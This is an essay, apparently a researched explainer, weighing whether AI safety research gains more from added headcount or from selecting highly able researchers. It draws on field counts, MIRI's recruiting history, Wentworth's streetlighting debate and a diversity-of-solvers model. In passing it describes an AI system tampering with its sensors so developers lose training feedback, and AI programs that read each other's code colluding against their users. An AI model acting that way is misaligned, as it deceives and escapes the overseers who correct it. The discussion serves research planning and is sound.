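# AI safety research: more people or more able people?

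## The size of the field and what the dispute compares

AI safety research is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Technical researchers study the systems themselves. Some look inside a language model to find out how it arrives at an answer, and others attack a model to see what makes its safeguards fail. Alignment, a part of technical work, is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Non-technical safety work covers policy, forecasting and advocacy.

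People who fund AI safety research, hire for it or train newcomers disagree about what holds it back. Some think progress depends mainly on finding a few exceptionally able researchers. Others think the field has far too few people and turns away many who would do the work well. A third view is that ability and numbers matter about equally.

"Ability" here usually means general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on quite different ones, such as continuing a number series or mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists call what these tests measure in common *g*, or informally "raw intelligence". An IQ score estimates *g* on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

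The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. In a city of a million people whose scores follow the curve exactly, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 159,000 people score above 115, 23,000 above 130, 1,350 above 145, and 30 above 160. Raising a cut-off from 115 to 130 therefore shrinks the group by a factor of seven, and raising it from 145 to 160 shrinks it by a factor of more than forty. Real scores follow the curve less closely at the extremes, where tests are also least accurate, so the figure for 160 is only illustrative. If safety research needs people from the far end of the curve, there are few to find, and most already have other work.

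Headcount is the number of people doing the research, in full-time equivalents (FTEs) where possible, so two people working half time count as one FTE. The pool is everyone an organisation considers for a research place. The bar is the lowest assessed level of ability at which it accepts a candidate. Selection panels can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from an application, a test score or an interview.

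### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work at 67 active organisations and about 500 in non-technical work at 49. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He fitted an exponential curve to technical FTEs since 2010 and found growth of 21% a year. For non-technical FTEs he fitted a straight line and put growth at roughly 30% a year, which must be an average because linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

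McAleese explained his method in replies to readers. He found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites himself. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum still has an earlier technical total of 620, from before he removed an organisation he had listed twice.

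McAleese's growth rate is less reliable than his total. He assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010, the same number as in 2025. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. A commenter who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world then did this kind of research; McAleese's curve shows about 50, and he agreed that this was too high. Comparing his published totals for 2022 and 2025 overstates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. The technical total rose from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and the non-technical total from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. Technical growth of 20–30% a year seems a fair estimate. Another commenter estimated that capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful,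 is growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety research is growing quickly, but more slowly than capabilities research.

Several readers thought the total was too low. One noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward, and inferred that he keeps discovering people who had already been working for years. If that pattern continued, the true figure today would be 50–100% higher, or some 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But McAleese had also changed his assumption about how organisations grow, which by itself raises the early figures, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university made a stronger objection. He argued that the post really counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It therefore leaves out academics who do the same work under another name, and most Chinese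 institutes. McAleese accepted the point about what he was counting. There is also some overcounting. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25 non-technical FTEs, guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

The count is most doubtful for the large AI companies. McAleese estimates from their research agendas and output that Anthropic has 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but he conceded that his figures might be low. Parmy Olson (2026) asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai for an estimate after the companies declined to give her figures, and published it in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon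 Musk's xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. It counted 119 at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure.

Part of the difference comes from definitions. According to the full column, which Mint carried, Glass.ai deliberately used a broad definition. It included security work, efforts to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and even people who take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figures too low, and Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, but none of the companies gave its own number. Their objection may well be right, but it is hard to give it much weight without the data that would settle it, which the companies hold.

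Publications show by far the steepest growth. To study how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, first looked for safety papers among 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences. They found 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, so the share of accepted papers is a better measure of growth. It rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Language models classified the papers from titles and abstracts alone. When a second model repeated the work, the two agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Classification errors could change the totals considerably, but they could hardly produce a 38-fold rise.

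That rise means the number of papers doubled every year, while staff grew by 21% a year. Both figures can be right. If McAleese's 600 people had written all 1,282 papers, they would have produced more than two each in a year, at conferences that reject most submissions, and many of them do not write for these conferences. Most of the authors are much more likely to be machine learning researchers outside his list who have taken up safety topics without changing jobs. The topics fit this explanation. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), attacks on models, and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with deception by models, methods for controlling them, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

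Paper counts depend at least as heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition, limited to highly capable systems and severe risks. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which used a much broader definition and a database of 260 million articles. It found about 30,000 safety papers in five years, which was still only 2% of AI research.

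Nobody seems to have published a headcount of the whole field since McAleese's. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023), that about 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and perhaps 800 more worked in complementary roles. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has since written in an undated reply to a reader that he is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. He gives no calculation and says that newer estimates made for 80,000 Hours remain unpublished.

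For this dispute, 600 technical FTEs is best treated as an estimate of the field's dedicated core, and it is probably low. Several times as many people do some safety research. Those who want the field to grow can draw on them and on the researchers who wrote the other 94% of conference papers.

### What "matters as much" has to mean

Research needs both people and ability, so asking which matters more in general is like asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a field. Examples help little, as the discussion under McAleese's post shows. One participant compared the Apollo programme, which involved roughly 400,000 people, with the law of universal gravitation, which was the work of one person, Newton.

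Evidence could answer a question about how to spend additional money. Suppose a funder has another million dollars. She can spend it on recruiting more people, through outreach, salaries and extra places on a fellowship (a selective, months-long programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor). Or she can spend it on choosing better among existing applicants, through paid trial projects, longer interviews or a second reader for every application. Numbers and ability matter equally, in this sense, if both options would produce about as much additional research progress.

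The same test can be applied to time instead of money, and the answer may be different. The scarcest time is that of research leads, who can choose a research direction and supervise others in it. A lead can spend a month supervising an extra newcomer or assessing candidates more carefully, but either way she loses that month for her own research. A fair comparison subtracts this loss from the benefit of each option, so the net gain from adding people can be negative even when everyone added does competent work.

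Some popular arguments are relevant to this comparison but do not settle it. The best researcher may be worth a hundred average ones, but this does not show that spending another million dollars on selection would find a second such person. The field's small size also does not show that the next recruit will be useful.

The returns to spending on numbers or on ability also change as a funder spends more on either. An ideal funder would move money from the less useful side to the more useful one until the last dollar did the same good on both. So anyone who says that ability and numbers matter equally at the margin is claiming that the present division of effort is about right, and that could stop being true within a year.

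The dispute also depends on whether progress means the volume of sound results or how soon the field solves its most important problems. More researchers will usually increase that volume, but growth could delay the solutions, for instance when the people closest to one spend their weeks supervising. People who speak of losing rapid progress fear this delay.

### Three ways to change who gets in

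Opponents in this debate often have different policies in mind. An organisation can lower its bar, keep the same bar and enlarge the pool of candidates, or change what the bar measures, for example by giving less weight to a timed test and more to a sample of research work.

To illustrate how different these are, suppose a programme has 1,000 applicants whose assessment scores follow a bell curve, and it accepts those who score at least two standard deviations (SD) above the applicants' average.

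| Policy | Applicants | Bar | Accepted | Average score of those accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1,000 | +2 SD | 23 | +2.4 SD |
| Lower the bar | 1,000 | +1.5 SD | 67 | +1.9 SD |
| Enlarge the pool | 2,940 | +2 SD | 67 | +2.4 SD |
| Change the measure | 1,000 | +2 SD on the new measure | 23, partly different people | +2.4 SD on the new measure |

Lowering the bar and enlarging the pool produce the same headcount here, but only lowering the bar reduces the average score. The original 23 people are still there and as able as before, so the lower average does harm only if the 44 newcomers take something from them, such as a mentor's attention, or if the newcomers' work misleads others. Enlarging the pool also adds 44 people who need mentors, and somebody has to find and assess 1,940 more applicants.

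The table also assumes that the new applicants resemble the old ones. This makes the larger pool look better than it is if the most able and motivated people had already applied, because fewer than 44 of the newcomers would then clear the bar. There could be more than 44 if the programme had previously been known at only a handful of universities.

Changing the measure used to select candidates does not increase the number of people admitted. It helps only if the new measure predicts the research people later produce better than the old one does. A person can therefore think that programmes reject too many good candidates and still want them to remain as selective as they are now.

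In practice, attracting more applicants tends to change how they are selected. A programme that attracts three times as many applicants but adds no places becomes more selective, even if nobody intended that. If the same reviewers must read all the applications, they have a third of the time for each and will probably rely more on whatever they can check quickly, such as the applicant's university.

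## The case for selecting hard on ability

The view that AI safety needs a few exceptional people is as old as the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, in 2000. He and his colleagues wanted to build "Friendly AI", a highly capable AI with goals that are good for humanity, and they expected a small team to do it. In a note to *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document he last updated in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to improve itself might take fewer resources to develop than he had thought.

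### The Singularity Institute's search for recruits

Yudkowsky (2008) set a very high standard for ability. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalled having trouble explaining to an eager volunteer with a master's degree in chemistry that "he didn't have a hope". The man replied that if someone with his degree wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone. Yudkowsky's answer was that people have trouble distinguishing levels of ability above their own. That is a good reason to distrust the volunteer's view of himself, but it also applies to the people selecting candidates. A panel can identify candidates below its own level much more easily than it can rank those above it, and the institute most wanted the ones above.

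An organization can select hard on ability and still employ people who aren't geniuses. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post distinguished the claim that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would outdo six geniuses from the claim that 2,000 passable programmers would outdo the four geniuses and their assistants. Someone who believes in hard selection can hire the assistants and still see no use for the 2,000 programmers.

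Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, turned the idea into a recruitment plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). He wanted "superhero mathematicians". They would need roughly the ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world competition for school pupils, because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics. They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He wrote that the number of people on Earth who met all these conditions "may be very close to 0".

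Muehlhauser had a reason for keeping the team small that did not depend on how much each member could contribute. He expected most of the work to be about how to build AI systems, and thought it could become dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. He also worried that Google or a hedge fund might hire team members away and gain everything they knew. If he was right, each new member adds to the risk of the work spreading, even if they also help with the research.

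Requiring all of these qualities can leave very few candidates. If 500 people a year reach the mathematical standard, and one in ten of them has each of the other five qualities, independently of the rest, then on average one person every 200 years has all six. If training could raise each share to one in three, about two people a year would qualify. Muehlhauser's plan relied on this kind of training. He thought mathematical ability was more fixed than the other qualities, so he proposed finding people who had it, teaching them about AI risk and rationality, and keeping the few who became committed. The best of those would work with the institute for a three-month trial.

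Several olympiad medallists commented on the plan. One gold medallist had hardly used his mathematics since university and doubted that his medal still predicted much. Paul Christiano, a silver medallist who was already a research associate of the institute and later became one of the field's best-known researchers, thought he had won his medal narrowly. He still defended contests as a way to find young people. He wrote that contests miss most people of similar ability, but that until someone has a research record, they produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign an outsider can see. That makes them right for an organisation that wants five people and fears a bad hire, but a field that is short of researchers should worry more about the people they miss.

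Other readers thought the plan called for the wrong mix of people. One said it seemed to have room for only one philosophically minded member, Yudkowsky, and asked who would catch his mistakes. A commenter on a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, an eminent physicist then aged 60, if he offered to help.

By then, the institute had struggled to recruit for years. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a discussion of the institute under its older initials, a commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had spent several years on blogs and a book, partly to attract a team, and named recruitment and secrecy as the big problems. A high bar can also deter people who would meet it. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited applications after 15 readers of LessWrong,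 the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, had spent the summer working at a house in California. It mentions that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had never contacted the institute because they weren't sure they were "good enough". Salamon doesn't say what made them doubt themselves, but stories like the one about the chemist probably added to such doubts.

By 2013 MIRI was holding workshops for mathematicians, and Christiano was developing a result from one of them. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether this work would directly improve the outcome from AI and whether MIRI was aiming at the right people. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI once supported, later credited MIRI with important progress in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems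 reason. But she also thought it had become something of an echo chamber, had engaged too little with earlier research out of hubris, and had organised itself poorly. MIRI recruited narrowly, but it also kept secrets and took on an extremely hard problem, so its history is weak evidence for or against narrow recruitment.

### Wentworth's argument from the state of the field

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, made the fullest recent case in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He starts from the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth thinks that most people in AI safety are "streetlighting", meaning that they work on easy problems whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He links to earlier essays in support of this, but his purpose is to explain how a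 field could end up this way, not to convince doubters.

Wentworth's main explanation doesn't assume that anyone is foolish. In his example, Alice and Bob are new computer science graduates from a middling university, and each gets a small grant or a place at MATS, the best-known fellowship in AI safety. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge spot errors. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realizes she has made no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob has some toy results that he and his funders can see, so he feels he is making progress and carries on. Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to any likely bottleneck in alignment, but that is very hard to measure,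 while his output is easy to measure.

This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones, and each year 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy problems continue. After two years, 2 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so the share working on easy problems has risen from 50% to 94%. As Wentworth points out, the same would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

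Wentworth's second explanation covers people who give up on a hard problem before any funder has had a chance to discourage them. Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, realises that an AI system might tamper with its sensors. In extreme cases, the developers could no longer detect that anything was wrong and would lose the feedback they need for training. She wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds returns to something easier. Later she may say that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never considers whether the switch was justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He expects AI companies to select among theories of risk in a similar way. For example, a chief executive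 who wants to win the race will adopt an expert's view that seems to permit racing.

Wentworth therefore argues that the field should recruit people who can see a way into the hard problems, because they have less reason to flinch from them and can show their funders progress. He puts the necessary intelligence and technical knowledge at about the level of a "physics postdoc", a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate, but he doesn't require the degree and has only an undergraduate one himself. By his account, the field has instead relied on student clubs of effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good, whose members are fairly typical science and engineering students. He has tried to train people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also keep the new physicists in their own community, mostly apart from the existing field, so that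 they don't absorb its priorities.

If all of this is right, adding a hundred ordinary recruits won't help solve the problems that matter. Nate Soares of MIRI goes further and doubts that adding researchers speeds up such work much in any case.

### Whether easy work is wasted work

Many of Wentworth's critics attacked the assumption he had declined to defend. One commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. The lists Wentworth relies on differ from one another, and Christiano has published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky's list. The same commenter guessed that researchers who stuck with doomed approaches had historically set the field back about as much as streetlighting had. Disagreement about the hard problems also complicates recruitment, because a funder who wants people making progress on them has to decide whose list to use. Another commenter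 doubted that Alice was right to stop. Nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge or debate must fail, and people may have given up at the first obstacle.

In LessWrong's yearly review, where users reassess older posts, one reviewer gave Wentworth's post a score of −4 and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. In the simplest version of that argument, a researcher multiplies the importance of a problem by her chance of making progress on it. If the hard problem is ten times as important but she is a hundred times less likely to make progress, she does more good on the easier one. So easier work could be the right choice for most individuals. But this argument only works if the easier problem has some value, and Wentworth thinks that much current research has practically none. Another reviewer, who gave the post +4, liked its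 account of flinching but thought that people with good research taste can also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

The most productive exchange was with Leo Gao, a researcher known for his work on language models. Gao agreed that most alignment research is poor, but said that this is true of many fields, where a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted that, but was troubled that the most popular work in alignment was poor too. Gao replied that many academics had disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size and data, when it came out. He wrote that it was unclear at the time whether GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence or a passing amusement.

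Gao's history shows that experts can dismiss incremental work that turns out to be essential. It can't show that any particular line of safety research will prove essential, and Gao himself said that interpretability might be a dead end. But Wentworth conceded in reply that he doesn't count interpretability as part of the streetlit mainstream, and that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field seems to have. Interpretability is one of the three topics that account for most of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. His concession therefore makes "most of the field is wasted" much harder to defend, though Wentworth would say that the lack of time is exactly the problem.

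Wentworth's account of incentives holds up better. A junior researcher in the thread thought that almost everyone at that stage chases papers for too long, and would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. Someone on the MATS team, who disagreed with Wentworth about much else, accepted that fellows should not feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of funding without a six-month deadline. Another participant, who had met 100–200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought that the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work. This evidence is anecdotal but believable, especially from people with no wish to help Wentworth's case. It also suggests that giving longer grants to some of the people already in the field would be a cheaper remedy than recruiting physicists.

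### Who joins, and which qualities are scarce

Wentworth was at least partly wrong about where newcomers come from. According to the MATS team member, only about 20% of participants in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, most applicants had come through, in descending order, personal recommendations, posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and student groups. However, MATS is only one programme, and these figures don't measure how much mathematics recruits knew or whether they were good enough. A thirty-year-old software engineer may have no better idea than Alice did of how to start work on eliciting latent knowledge.

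The commenter aysja questioned whether the hard parts of alignment require very high *g*, and argued that work in a field without settled methods needs good judgement about evidence, creativity, independence, obsessive drive and, above all, a willingness to stay confused for years. Einstein, for example, took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. Another participant liked this argument but doubted it, because they had seen no promising output from people with these traits who were not also visibly clever. Examples such as Einstein are also subject to survivorship bias, since people who were just as obsessed but wrong rarely have biographies written about them.

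Wentworth clarified in a reply to aysja that he had chosen physics postdocs for his post mostly because of "the large volume of applied math tools they have". He considered raw *g* necessary too, and said they have plenty of it. People usually start on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing a technique from there. The more fields they know, the more often this happens. He thought people could in principle learn most of this alone, and that those who fail usually lose motivation. One reader was surprised and said the post had not conveyed this.

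I think this weakens the argument as a case for selecting on general ability. Wentworth now treats ability as a minimum and chooses among the people who meet it for what they know, which a test of *g* would not measure. He wants to change what is measured at least as much as he wants to raise the standard. A funder could also increase the supply of such people by paying able and persistent newcomers to study for several years.

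Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped build the AI safety field in France, was the only person in the thread who had tried recruiting for intelligence on any scale, and he thought it had failed. About two years earlier, he had set out to find people mainly by "pure intellect and raw IQ". He organised a symposium on corrigibility (making AI systems that allow people to correct them) and invited olympiad medallists and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of the most selective schools in France. He reported that the best students there were not the ones who succeeded in the field in the long run. Those who did were motivated, had read Yudkowsky's essays, belonged to the EA movement, reasoned well about evidence and were willing to publish their work online. ML4Good, a series of training bootcamps, scores applicants on several indicators because pure IQ correlates little with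 lasting good work.

Segerie's report is worth taking seriously because he had reason to hope for the opposite result. But he gives no data, and does not say how many people he followed, how he knew their IQ, or what he counted as good work. Nearly everyone he invited was already near the top of the scale, and among such people even a strong general relationship between intelligence and output would look weak. People who had already read the field's work and had friends in it may also have found it easier to get a job there. Segerie acknowledged that he had recruited students, whereas Wentworth was asking for people with years of further training. Another participant from the same French circle said that they had not tried to recruit doctoral students at all. Segerie's report is therefore evidence against picking young people on raw intelligence alone, but much weaker evidence about postdocs.

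### Recruiting physicists and mathematicians

Nobody in the thread had good evidence that physicists do better. Wentworth's main example was the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Many of them seemed to him to see ways into the hard problems and to be making progress. He didn't say who had made progress or on what, and half a year later a commenter asked whether anything had come out of the conference. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered but did not share Wentworth's view of everyone else. He thinks theoretical work is neglected and possibly crucial, but he also called research on debate, the topic Wentworth gave to Bob, vitally important.

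Segerie's counterexample was Scott Aaronson, an eminent theoretical computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI for a time. In Segerie's opinion, Aaronson did exactly what Wentworth complains of and applied techniques he already knew from his old field. Segerie admitted that this was a sample of one, but it does point to a real difficulty with borrowing tools. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether someone has brought a powerful method to the right problem or chosen the problem to suit the method.

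Physicists who want to work on AI safety may also find no obvious way in. A doctoral student in field theory wrote about being glad to work as an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions, but knew of nothing to apply for except MATS and feared ending up on streetlight research there. One person advised avoiding the existing field's ideas and talking to other physicists. Another recommended MATS as a quick way to see many research directions, and a third warned that it would use up the student's energy and hope on fashionable topics.

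In September 2026, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, published *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey with the stated purpose of recruiting other mathematicians. He arranges it by mathematical field, so that a logician or a geometer can turn straight to the relevant part, and includes open problems that require no experience in AI safety.

His opening example concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and a program named FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A team that included Christiano and Yudkowsky proved that two FairBots cooperate, although it might seem that each would wait forever for the other. The proof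 uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can verify this about the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long two copies must search before they cooperate. A logician could start on that question now without knowing how to train a language model. The benefit for safety is less certain. Levine warns that AI systems that can read each other this well might also collude against the people they work for.

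Levine's approach fits Wentworth's clarification better than the original post. He looks for people who already have the tools and sets no minimum for general ability, so in practice he is adding highly trained candidates to the pool. He also asks them to begin from their own specialities, the approach Segerie criticized in Aaronson's case. The survey is only weeks old, so it is too early to know how many mathematicians will respond. But solving a problem would be better evidence of a recruit's ability than a medal or a doctorate, at least for problems that someone has already stated precisely.

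## The case for bringing in more people

Levine sets no minimum for general ability and only wants mathematicians who can make progress on his problems. Many people would open the field much further, for several reasons. Some of these reasons are better arguments for changing how people are chosen than for bringing in more of them.

### Whether safety research needs geniuses

One objection to hard selection is that nobody has defined "genius". People who look for it rarely say what they measure, and they often judge candidates in conversation, where someone who is nervous or has an unfamiliar way of talking can seem less able than they are. Interviewers are probably not geniuses themselves, and may give too much weight to a famous university or an earlier fellowship. People also associate brilliance with men more readily than with women, a stereotype that appears early in childhood. And some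 capable people who hear that the field needs geniuses will rule themselves out, as Salamon's hesitant applicants nearly did.

Those who make this objection also think research takes more than intelligence. A researcher has to keep going after failed experiments, report results honestly, show unfinished work to critics and drop an idea when the evidence goes against it. The field also needs software engineers who can run important experiments without contributing any theory.

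Their historical example is the study of the atom. They name seven scientists who are little known today, including Edmund Stoner, Charles Bury and John Nicholson. Each had an idea or two about atomic structure that better-known scientists such as Niels Bohr could build on, though some of these ideas were wrong. Nicholson's theory relied on elements that don't exist, but it included the idea that angular momentum in an atom comes in fixed steps, which Bohr used in his own model. So a mistaken theory can still help a field progress. But the example doesn't show that people of ordinary ability can make such contributions, because someone can be much less famous than Bohr and still be brilliant.

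When one advocate made this case to an audience of effective altruists, a reader asked for examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from geniuses. Another reader thought the request unfair because answering it meant publicly describing a working researcher that way. The advocate named no one and said such judgements would be subjective. This reluctance is understandable, but it leaves the claim that such people can do valuable research without evidence from AI safety. A fellowship could provide some without naming anyone by comparing the later work of the people it rated highest with that of the people it only just accepted.

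Most of these complaints are about how organisations select people, and a programme could address them without adding places. For example, if interviewers mistake confidence for ability, the programme can replace the interview with a sample of research work. The case for more places depends on evidence of how many good candidates programmes now reject.

### How much slow progress can show

Pessimists sometimes argue that years of work on alignment have produced little. The usual reply is that hardly anyone has worked on it. One advocate of growth counted about 150 people working full time on technical safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier, and thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades.

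If the field grew at a steady rate from 5 people to 150 over ten years, its researchers did roughly 430 years of work in total. Suppose a major breakthrough takes 10,000 researcher-years on average. The chance of seeing none in 430 is then about 96%, so we learn almost nothing from the lack of a breakthrough. If a breakthrough took only 100 researcher-years, the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore evidence against the view that alignment is easy, but we can't tell from it whether the problem is hard or impossible.

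The same calculation gives a reason for adding researchers. At 10,000 researcher-years per breakthrough, McAleese's 600 technical researchers would need about 17 years for one, while 10,000 researchers would need a year. But that assumes progress rises in proportion to headcount, which Soares and others dispute.

Another version of the argument compares safety with the rest of AI research. In 2023, people who wanted a far larger effort contrasted about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. That ratio, about 1 to 300, exaggerates the imbalance, because most machine learning researchers don't build the most advanced systems. At OpenAI that year, about seven of 400 people were on the team for scalable alignment, which looks for methods that would still work on systems more capable than the people supervising them. In 2026, a broad count by Glass.ai found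 that about one in thirty staff at four leading companies worked on safety.

The people who made this comparison wanted the world's best machine learning researchers, and projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Like Wentworth, they thought that hardly anybody was working on the central problem. But Wentworth wants people with the mathematics of a physics postdoc, whereas they expected little from theory and a lot from experiments on real models. A funder who accepts that the field has recruited the wrong people still has to choose between these two kinds of recruit.

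Advocates of growth also expect more people to try more approaches, which makes it more likely that one of them works. A critic replied that after about five years of growth there were many more research groups, but the critic could find almost no new research agendas. An advocate who found this surprising suggested that newcomers defer to their mentors, or that joining an existing agenda on a hard problem is easier than inventing one. If so, new researchers will add variety only if funders support them in disagreeing with their mentors.

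### The argument from urgency

Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made the most urgent appeal for recruits in 2026. She addressed people who think superintelligence (AI more capable than humans in every respect) may be a year or two away. She asked them to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, even if they were already doing important work on something else. She thought the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, though there might be more time.

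She borrowed a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and of 80,000 Hours itself. If only a year remains and changing career takes three months, a newcomer has nine months of useful work. Someone who waits a month before starting the change loses a ninth of that time, or 11%.

The same reasoning suggests that slow training is a poor use of time if only a year is left. Someone who needs nine months to become useful would have three months to contribute, and someone who needs the years of technical study that Wentworth recommends would have none. Supervisors would also lose part of that year to training people. Very short timelines therefore strengthen the case for recruits who can start almost at once, such as experienced engineers, and weaken the case for students. If ten years are left, a year of training takes a tenth of the time and may well be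 worth it.

Rodriguez called for everybody who can help, but she did not suggest that organisations should lower their hiring bar. She said many organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people, and that they want recruits who already understand the field and can direct their own work. She advised applicants to study and to build projects that show what they can do.

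AI safety can have too many applicants and still be short of the right people. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. If most of those applicants need supervision and employers want people who don't, more applications will mainly lead to more rejections. But if MATS is turning away people who could already work independently, assessing applicants better is more urgent than attracting more of them.

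### Whether a varied group can beat the best individuals

The most technical argument for wider recruitment comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and must choose between the 20 top scorers and 20 picked at random. They show that the random group does better under some conditions.

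The simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the step leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three does. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, so the group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. If the steps can be any whole number from 1 to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

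The solvers who do best alone on a particular circle tend to have similar steps, and so they get stuck in the same places. A random group has more different steps to try. These are the average values that the groups reached over 50 trials:

| Group size | Longest step | Best individuals | Random individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

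The solvers differed very little in ability. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 averaged 87.3 when working alone, and the worst averaged 84.3. The random group therefore gained variety while losing very little individual performance.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Let X be a finite set of possible solutions and V a function that gives each one a value, with a single best solution x\*. Each type of solver is a function φ that takes a starting point x to a stopping point φ(x). A solver never makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and starting again from its stopping point changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). They then assume:

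- **Difficulty:** no type reaches x\* from every starting point.
- **Diversity:** at every point except x\*, at least one type moves somewhere else.
- **Uniqueness:** a single type has the highest average performance.

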